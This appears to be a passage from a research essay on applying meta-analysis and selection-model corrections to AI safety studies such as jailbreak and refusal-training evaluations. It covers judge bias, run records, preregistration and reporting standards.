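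| Relative chance of reporting a non-significant result | No bias | Bias of 0.10 | Bias of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Under ideal conditions, published results can show which row is right, because selective reporting changes the share of results that are significant. In this example, it raises the share from 75% to 91%. But no number of studies can show which column is right, because a bias that all the studies share appears in the likelihood only as part of the sum $\theta + b$. A true effect of 0.20 with a bias of 0.10 therefore fits exactly as well as a true effect of 0.30 with no bias.

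With real data, even choosing the row is hard. *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets* estimated that researchers reported about 60% of non-significant results. When it assumed no heterogeneity, it estimated much stronger selection, because selective reporting then had to account for all the extreme results. P-hacking causes a similar problem. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) notes that questionable research practices and unpublished null results both produce an excess of barely significant results, and that its own method can't tell them apart.

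Assumptions about how errors shrink can sometimes replace the missing information. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied papers that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Accuracy should rise with the amount of training data, but the published accuracies fall. In their model, a team with data from $n$ people obtains an accuracy of

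$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \text{error}, \qquad \text{error} \sim N\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt n},\, \frac{c^2}{n}\right)$$

and publishes only if $y_n$ exceeds some threshold. $A$ is the accuracy with unlimited data, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so accuracy approaches $A$ from below. The term $\zeta/\sqrt n$ is the bias from overfitting, which happens when researchers keep adjusting a model until it fits quirks of their test data. As in the joint model, the filter applies to the biased number.

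Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of $A$ with large studies published later. For Alzheimer's disease they estimated 0.88 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.96), and a later study of 85,721 brain scans reported 0.91. For schizophrenia they estimated 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81), and the later result was 0.80. But for autism they estimated 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93), and a later study with a sample size of 1,026 reported only 0.75.

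Their approach works only for errors that disappear in large studies. A lenient judge is just as lenient with 10,000 prompts as with 100, so a safety reviewer needs outside data. Replications can provide it if researchers report all of them and score the same responses with both the original judge and accurate human labellers. In the example where every study has a bias of 0.10, the published results average 0.395, while replications would average 0.30 with the original judge and 0.20 with the human labellers. The drop from 0.395 to 0.30 measures selective reporting, and the drop from 0.30 to 0.20 measures the judge's bias. Without replications, reviewers can still use human labels for the published studies' responses to detect the judge's bias, and run records to detect selective reporting.

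### Existing meta-analyses

As of December 2026, no meta-analysis of jailbreaks or safety training seems to have used a selection model, let alone a joint one. The same is probably true of interpretability. Reviews in this field mostly classify methods or run new tests instead of pooling published results. *SoK* (2025), for example, classifies jailbreak guardrails and evaluates existing ones within a common framework.

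An older review of privacy attacks, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, did pool success rates and found that attackers had re-identified an average of 26.2% of records. It calculated that 23 unpublished studies with success rates of 10% would be needed to lower that average significantly. This shows how easily unpublished studies could change the average, but not whether such studies exist.

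Meta-analyses of AI's effects on people usually check for publication bias with Egger's test and trim-and-fill. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of publication bias with either method in its data on learning to program. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Egger's test was significant, but trim-and-fill added no studies.

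The same disagreement appears in a much larger project, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). *AutoAnalysis* is a living meta-analysis, which is updated as new studies appear. AI agents search for experiments on people working with AI, decide which to include, extract the results and pool them. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

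In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger effects (p < 0.001 on Egger's test), but trim-and-fill added no missing results and left the estimate at 0.53. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out selective reporting. True effects varied so much between experiments that neither check is very informative. A selection model would at least have shown how far the estimate might fall.

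The closest precedent is *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a living meta-analysis, updated every two months, of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics. The November version has 37 studies and an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72. Strohmaier and colleagues checked this estimate for publication bias with the multilevel version of RoBMA, which includes selection models. The probability of bias fell from a prior of 50% to 27% after seeing the data, which is only weak evidence against bias.

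RoBMA's corrected estimate was 0.50, almost the same as before, but the correction moved the lower end of the interval to zero (0.00 to 0.72). Readers who looked only at the estimate would miss this change. Selection models usually lose precision in this way, as van Assen explains in *Low(er) precision of estimators of selection models*.

Corrections have made a larger difference elsewhere in education research. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a highly cited 2025 meta-analysis that found large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis showing substantial publication bias. The journal retracted the original almost a year later, citing discrepancies in the analysis.

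### Reading 100,000 papers by machine

Reviewers can also study selective reporting on a large scale. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to extract data from 101,475 political science articles. Among those that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

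To estimate the filter, Briggs and colleagues compared these shares with what they would expect if researchers reported everything. They assumed that three quarters of tested hypotheses are true and, based on earlier estimates of statistical power, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time. About 80% of tests should then give null results. In a study with five independent tests, all five would be null 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). The observed share was under 2%, which implies a severe filter. They estimated that a study with five null results has only a 3.8% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Across a range of plausible assumptions, significant results were 10 to 100 times as likely to appear as null ones.

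This gives a safety reviewer another way to choose plausible values for the selection function, without estimating them from the pool being corrected. But the reviewer would need to know how often safety techniques fail when researchers first try them, and would probably have to count results that beat the previous best instead of statistically significant ones. Briggs and colleagues also coded only abstracts, so some of the missing null results may appear later in the same papers.

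### A protocol for one narrow question

A first meta-analysis of this kind should address a narrow question, such as how much extra training on examples of refusals changes the odds that an openly downloadable model gives a harmful response, with one attempt per prompt. The effect size would be the log odds ratio comparing the same model before and after the training, with a covariate for whether the prompts used a jailbreak.

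The reviewer would register the question, the coding rules and the main analysis before searching. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a small precedent, with a preregistered plan for two people to code each of at least 30 alignment papers on five features.

Vaccaro and colleagues started from database searches and earlier reviews, then had agents follow citations in both directions from every included paper. This search produced 15,495 records, of which 420 met the criteria. They excluded preprints, but a safety review should include them to avoid adding another filter on which results are counted. The search should also cover papers that use refusal training only as a baseline, since the researchers had no reason to make it look good.

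Inclusion criteria should depend on a study's design, not its result. Studies need a matching estimand and enough data to calculate a standard error. When data are missing, the reviewer can ask the authors for them, as Strohmaier and colleagues did, and list studies that reported "no improvement" without numbers. Mathur and VanderWeele (2021), in *Methods to address confounding and other biases in meta-analyses*, recommend routine sensitivity analyses but stress that these don't replace strict eligibility criteria.

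**Extraction.** The reviewer should record each result exactly as the paper reports it, because the selection function uses that number. Other fields would include the counts before and after training, the base model, the prompt set, the judge, the number of seeds, and whether the training was the paper's own method or a baseline. The maximum response length also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, and they suspect judge error, since adding text rarely makes a harmful response harmless.

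The reviewer should ask people to label a sample of responses from before and after the training. Nguyen and colleagues show that a judge with different error rates on two attacks can rank the weaker attack higher, and the same could happen with two versions of a model.

AI agents could do most of the extraction. Briggs and colleagues found that their model missed fewer features of the articles than trained graduate students did, at about a thousandth of the cost. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different company check samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers, and two models can make the same mistake.

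Results from the same paper are related, and so are results from different papers that share a model or a prompt set. Papers that share prompts also share some chance error, because their results depend on how hard those prompts happen to be. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two separate runs of one attack on an undefended model succeeded on many of the same requests (a correlation of 0.62). Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards that weren't separate guard models.

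Vaccaro and colleagues use a model with separate levels for results and experiments, and standard errors that allow for overlapping samples. For a selection model, a reviewer can follow *A meta-analysis of the effects of mindfulness meditation training on self-reported interoception*, which calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters of related results. A safety reviewer could do this twice, clustering first by paper and then by base model, and report the wider interval. An unknown correlation may not matter much. Strohmaier and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.7 between measurements on the same group, and the average effect stayed between 0.516 and 0.536 when they tried values from 0 to 0.9.

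For a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer would fit the joint model, then refit it over a grid of biases and selection ratios chosen in advance, like the one in the table above. The grid should include a worst case that counts only the results that selection does not favour. In the example with a bias of 0.10, the non-significant results average 0.18 as reported, so subtracting the bias gives a worst-case effect of 0.08.

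The grid also shows which data would help most. With 30 independent results like those in the example, the selection-corrected average has a standard error of about 0.045. If human labelling puts the average bias at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, the joint estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.045^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.067$$

and a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.33. With unlimited papers the interval would still run from 0.10 to 0.30, so the reviewer would soon learn more by labelling responses than by finding more papers.

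## What studies would have to report

A reviewer following that protocol would still have to guess several numbers that the original researchers knew but didn't publish, such as how many training runs they tried. Each correction needs only a few of these numbers, so we can use the formulas to list what studies should report.

### From the formulas to a list

| What researchers would report | What a reviewer learns from it | What the reviewer can't correct without it |
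|---|---|---|
| Every seed and its result | How much results vary between runs | Intervals that are too narrow for claims about a training method |
| The number of variants tried | How far the best is likely to exceed the average | The excess from reporting only the best |
| The outcome of each attempt on each prompt | The standard error, and how closely results that share prompts are related | Different numbers of attempts, and double counting of related results |
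| The judge's errors, checked against human labels | The size and direction of the judge's bias | A bias that all the studies share |
| The main outcome, fixed before the first run | Which result the researchers meant to report | Switched outcomes |
| A public entry for every study started | How many studies are missing | The number of missing studies, beyond a minimum |

The reviewer also needs the details that define the estimand, such as the model version, the judge and the number of attempts. When a paper left out such details, Ulurmak and Kurban kept only a narrower, qualitative version of its claim. They didn't treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the judge or the number of attempts was unclear.

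Most of this fits in a run record, which lists everything a study tried. In this invented example, a team decided before starting that its main outcome would be the number of harmful responses to 150 prompts, with one attempt per prompt.

| Run | Variant | Seed | Harmful responses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short training | 1 | 71 | Finished |
| 2 | Short training | 2 | 78 | Finished |
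| 3 | Long training | 1 | 60 | Finished |
| 4 | Long training | 2 | 69 | Finished |
| 5 | Long training | 3 | 66 | Finished |
| 6 | Long training | 4 | None | Stopped early by a hardware fault |

Run 3 has the best result, 40%, but the three finished runs with long training average 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Readers given only the 40% could not correct it. If the paper also gave the number of runs and the standard deviation, they could use the best-of-$k$ formula to estimate the average as 42.6%, close to the actual 43.3%. The record also helps readers choose between variants, because it shows that long training beats short training by 6.3 points, about twice the spread between seeds.

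Run 6 belongs in the record even though it has no result. A hardware fault is unrelated to how safe the model was, but a team might also stop a run because the early results looked poor. Readers can't ask why a run stopped if they don't know it existed.

Per-prompt outcomes matter most when a study compares two models. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts, and the first gives 17 harmful responses and the second gives 13. If the second model fails only on prompts where the first also fails, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.0 points. If they fail on entirely different prompts, the standard error is 5.5 points. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs a file with one row per prompt to know which standard error applies.

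Researchers should publish four counts for the judge: the successes it caught and missed, and the failures it labelled correctly and incorrectly. A single figure for agreement doesn't show whether the judge overestimates or underestimates the success rate. Suppose people find 40 successes among 100 responses. One judge counts all 40, plus ten failures, and gives a rate of 50%. Another misses ten of the successes, makes no other mistakes, and gives a rate of 30%. Both agree with the human labels 90% of the time and have a Cohen's kappa (a measure that allows for agreement by chance) of about 0.8, even though the first rate is ten points too high and the second is ten points too low.

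With a register of studies, a reviewer can count the missing ones instead of inferring their number from the published results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues, who followed up experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Franco and colleagues could calculate that share only because they knew which experiments had taken place.

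### What existing standards cover

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and frameworks for auditing AI lack guidance on rigorous reporting. Several groups have written reporting standards, and each covers some of what studies would have to report.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors answer 16 questions about each paper, and reviewers see the answers. The instructions reproduced in *Paper information checklist* allow authors to answer "no" if they give a reason, for example that error bars would take too much computing. That is reasonable for a single paper, but someone pooling results from 30 papers needs their standard errors.

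STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for describing tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should give the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the agreement between an automated judge and human graders. They should also say whether they chose the score that would count as worrying before or after running the test. In one of the paper's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can still meet every criterion. (McCaslin and colleagues also mention more general standards for machine learning, including the 2024 checklist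 REFORMS, which have authors describe their models, data, code and procedures.)

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for differences between training runs.

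The most demanding proposal is Keivan Navaie's code of eight principles, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It applies to both research papers and developers' reports, and it requires researchers to publish null and negative results.

| Item | STREAM | Canadian guidance | Navaie's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every seed | Number of test runs, with uncertainty | Confidence intervals, but no mention of seeds | Only through a general duty to report all results |
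| Number of variants tried | Results under other test conditions, but no count | No | Only through the same general duty |
| Outcome for each prompt | Number of prompts and one example | A description of the prompts | Through the release of data and test code |
| Judge's errors | Agreement with human graders, or a reason for not checking | How far people checked the automated scores | Not specifically |
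| Main outcome fixed in advance | Whether thresholds came before the test | No | Yes, with the analysis plan |
| Register of studies | No | No | Partly, because researchers register their plans |

None of the three specifically requires reporting the number of variants tried, which the best-of-$k$ correction needs. Navaie's duty to report all results should cover that number, but a team could easily decide that its early configurations were preparation rather than results.

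### How much researchers report now

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report and seven by none. One of those seven was stating concretely what evidence would show the report's conclusions to be wrong. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google labelled its confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores for comparison. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed.

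The virology test also shows why details as small as the question format matter. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers later ran both models in a harder format that required picking out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but few readers would have guessed that it could hide the newer model's advantage.

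For research papers, the evidence is thinner. Navaie coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study.

| Feature | Papers with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Tests the worst case or an adversary | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Discloses materials and methods | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

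The intervals are wide, and Navaie was the only coder, so the consistency of the coding can't be checked. The feature that scored zero required a paper to cite an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its own main claim. Other teams can rarely replicate a result before it is published, so the zero mainly means that no outside team checked these claims before publication. Some of the papers may have been replicated since.

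In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers for full reporting, which covers null results, conflicts of interest and the correction of errors. All of them got zero. He chose the papers for variety, not at random, and a second coder scored only three of them. Neither exercise shows that the researchers reported their results selectively. But if most papers are like these, reviewers will rarely have enough information to tell whether results were reported selectively.

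### Code that other teams can run

Papers that use the same benchmark may not have run the same test. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, checked the code behind 31 safety benchmarks, which covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models. Two researchers separately tried to run each benchmark, with up to four hours for setup and repairs, and the study kept the better outcome.

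Of the 31 benchmarks, seven had no public code to run. Of the other 24, 12 ran without changes (39% of the 31), nine ran after changes, and three never ran. Chu and colleagues conclude that the 61% that did not run unchanged need modifications, which overstates the problem because that figure includes the seven with no public code. Five of the 31 had flawless installation instructions. Newer benchmarks were no more likely to run than older ones.

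The repairs are a problem for pooling because different people fix the same benchmark differently. Six of the benchmarks had trouble with OpenAI's software library, which had changed the way programs call it. One of the two researchers rewrote the calls to suit the new version, while the other added code to make the old calls work. Both produced a working test. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the two fixes led to different scores. Still, two teams that name the same benchmark may have run different code without saying so. Researchers could largely prevent this by listing the exact version of every library and publishing any changes they make to someone else's benchmark.

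Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, found similar problems in a neighbouring field, research that uses language models to reproduce and confirm software vulnerabilities. Chen could access code or data for 59 of 104 papers. In a sample of 18 of those 59, the code ran as published for ten, ran for one more after Chen installed missing software, and failed for seven. Two other links, from a service that hosts code anonymously during peer review, worked when Chen first checked them but had expired by the time of the download.

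### Choosing the outcome in advance

A preregistered plan for a safety study would name the main outcome, including the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts. It would also state how many seeds the team will run and how the team will choose among configurations. The team can still explore afterwards, but readers can tell which results came from the plan. In the earlier example, two teams each published the more flattering of two results. A plan that specified either one attempt or 50 would have revealed that choice to readers.

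Preregistration doesn't guarantee that a result will be published, since a team can file a plan and then abandon the study. With a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so neither the authors nor the editors can withhold it because of its outcome.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) made the comparison from psychology mentioned earlier, in which 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports had positive results. To turn that into a selection ratio, suppose that a share $p$ of ordinary studies come out positive before any selection, and that positive results are $r$ times as likely to be published as negative ones. Then

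$$\frac{0.96}{0.04} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad r = \frac{24\,(1-p)}{p}$$

If ordinary studies would succeed as often as registered reports do, $p$ is 0.44 and $r$ is about 31. That ratio is close to the 26 to 34 that Andrews and Kasy's estimates imply for economics experiments.

But researchers may save registered reports for long shots, or for repeats of findings they doubt, because guaranteed publication helps most when they expect a negative result. If ordinary studies would succeed 60% of the time without bias, the ratio falls to 16, and at 80% it falls to 6. To explain the whole gap without any bias, ordinary studies would have to succeed 96% of the time. Nearly every hypothesis would have to be true, and nearly every study large enough to show it, which is hard to believe. The comparison is therefore good evidence that bias exists, but it doesn't measure the size of that bias well.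 The ratio also counts results that researchers adjusted until they were significant, because registered reports discourage that too.

Preregistered safety papers are hard to find. Zhang, Guan and colleagues registered their predictions for the second round of their guardrail experiments. Navaie's ten-paper pilot is part of the larger preregistered study mentioned earlier. In the neighbouring field, Chen fixed the search, the exclusion rules and the statistical tests in advance. The planned tests needed cases from many papers, and Chen had so far finished the cases from only one, so Chen labels all the results exploratory. Without a plan, Chen could easily have presented them as the main findings.

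None of these three papers introduces a new attack or defence. Researchers who do introduce one have the strongest reasons to choose a flattering outcome, so preregistering their studies would help readers most.

### The cost of extra runs

Repeating a training run can be very expensive, especially if it includes pretraining. But most of the list concerns runs a team has already done, and reporting those takes almost no extra work. A team that could afford only one run can say so. Its result will have no best-of-$k$ excess to remove, although readers still won't know how different the result of another run would have been.

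A reviewer can partly fill that gap by borrowing from other papers. The standard deviation from a handful of seeds is itself uncertain, by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of seeds. With two seeds that is about 70%, so the estimate is nearly useless by itself. But if 30 papers each report two seeds, the pooled estimate is uncertain by only about 13%, provided that the spread is similar across the papers. A second seed is therefore worth more to the field than to the team that pays for it, which may be why so few teams run one.

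Checking a judge also requires relatively few human labels. If people label 200 randomly chosen responses and disagree with the judge about 10% of them, the estimate of the judge's average error has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an error like that of the string-matching judge Souly and colleagues tested, which was off by 48 points.

Documentation also takes time, and Navaie acknowledges it could favour rich laboratories over small teams. He suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for independent checks, and that public bodies provide computing for replications. Authors may also benefit. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with working code had more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). However, benchmarks by prominent authors also had more citations, and the study couldn't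 separate the quality of the work from the fame of its authors.

### Exploratory work

Some researchers worry that registering plans would discourage the loose, playful work that produces new ideas. Navaie's code accommodates this by setting stricter requirements for claims with higher stakes. For early exploration, researchers would only have to label their conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For empirical claims meant to steer other research, they would also have to provide an analysis plan, report null results in full and share a package that lets others repeat the work. The full set of duties applies only to claims used to justify a deployment or a policy.

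Not every failed experiment deserves a paper. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* distinguishes sound experiments that found nothing from experiments that failed because the method was flawed, and warns that many careless failure reports could be worse than none. A run record mostly avoids this problem because a failed run takes up only one row. That row should give the reason for the failure, so that a reviewer can exclude runs with broken code without also excluding weak results.

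### Records that leave things out

A team that wants to look good can keep an incomplete record. Suppose it runs ten seeds and lists only the best five. A reader who averages those five will overestimate the method by about 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the team had published only the best run. Even a dishonest record can halve the error, but readers will probably trust it more than a single number.

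To guard against this, Navaie proposes that conferences and funders audit randomly chosen papers, and that a lottery decide which important claims an outside team has to verify. Researchers would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that any later change would leave a trace. If a conference audited 5% of its papers, a team that hid runs in ten papers would have a 40% chance of facing at least one audit. The auditors would need something to compare the record with, such as logs that the training software writes automatically.

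Registering several plans and publishing only the one that worked is harder to hide, because the unused plans stay on the register. Navaie concedes that a well-funded organisation could still produce convincing but empty paperwork. Nobody has yet tested whether his measures work; the eight-paper audit tested only whether people could apply the scoring system.

A laboratory that adopts all this alone also takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore expects little from voluntary adoption, and suggests that conferences require the records before accepting papers that make important safety claims. This seems right, since the same rule would then apply to every team that wants to publish there.

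### Commercial secrets and hazardous details

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A list of scores from different seeds gives away little about how a model works, but a count of full pretraining runs could reveal a company's budget. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show any sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in their reports. Navaie draws a comparison with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects without publishing how to make the drug.

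The same approach suits jailbreak research, where publishing everything can do harm. Chu and colleagues found that the public files of JailbreakBench contained 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts, 940 of them marked as successful, with no warning or access restriction. A reviewer doesn't need that text to calculate a standard error or a best-of-$k$ correction. A file could give each prompt a number and record only whether each attempt succeeded. If researchers gave each prompt the same number in every paper, a reviewer could also tell which results were related.

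The Canadian institute recommends sharing different details with different readers. The public would get the scores and a general description of the prompts, perhaps with harmless examples. Trusted bodies could see more under controls, and a model's developer could see the vulnerabilities themselves. The institute would also withhold a large part of many test sets because developers may train future models on anything public.

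Researchers could easily hide weak results by claiming they were too dangerous to publish. Under Navaie's code, a committee that includes an independent reviewer would have to approve each restriction, and its members would sign a public entry listing the kind of material withheld and when they would reconsider. Scores and counts would seldom qualify for restriction, because they are of little use to an attacker.

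Withholding the responses makes it harder to correct for judge errors, because outsiders can't check a judge against human labels if they can't read what it judged. A trusted third party could instead label a random sample and publish only the four counts, which are all the correction requires.
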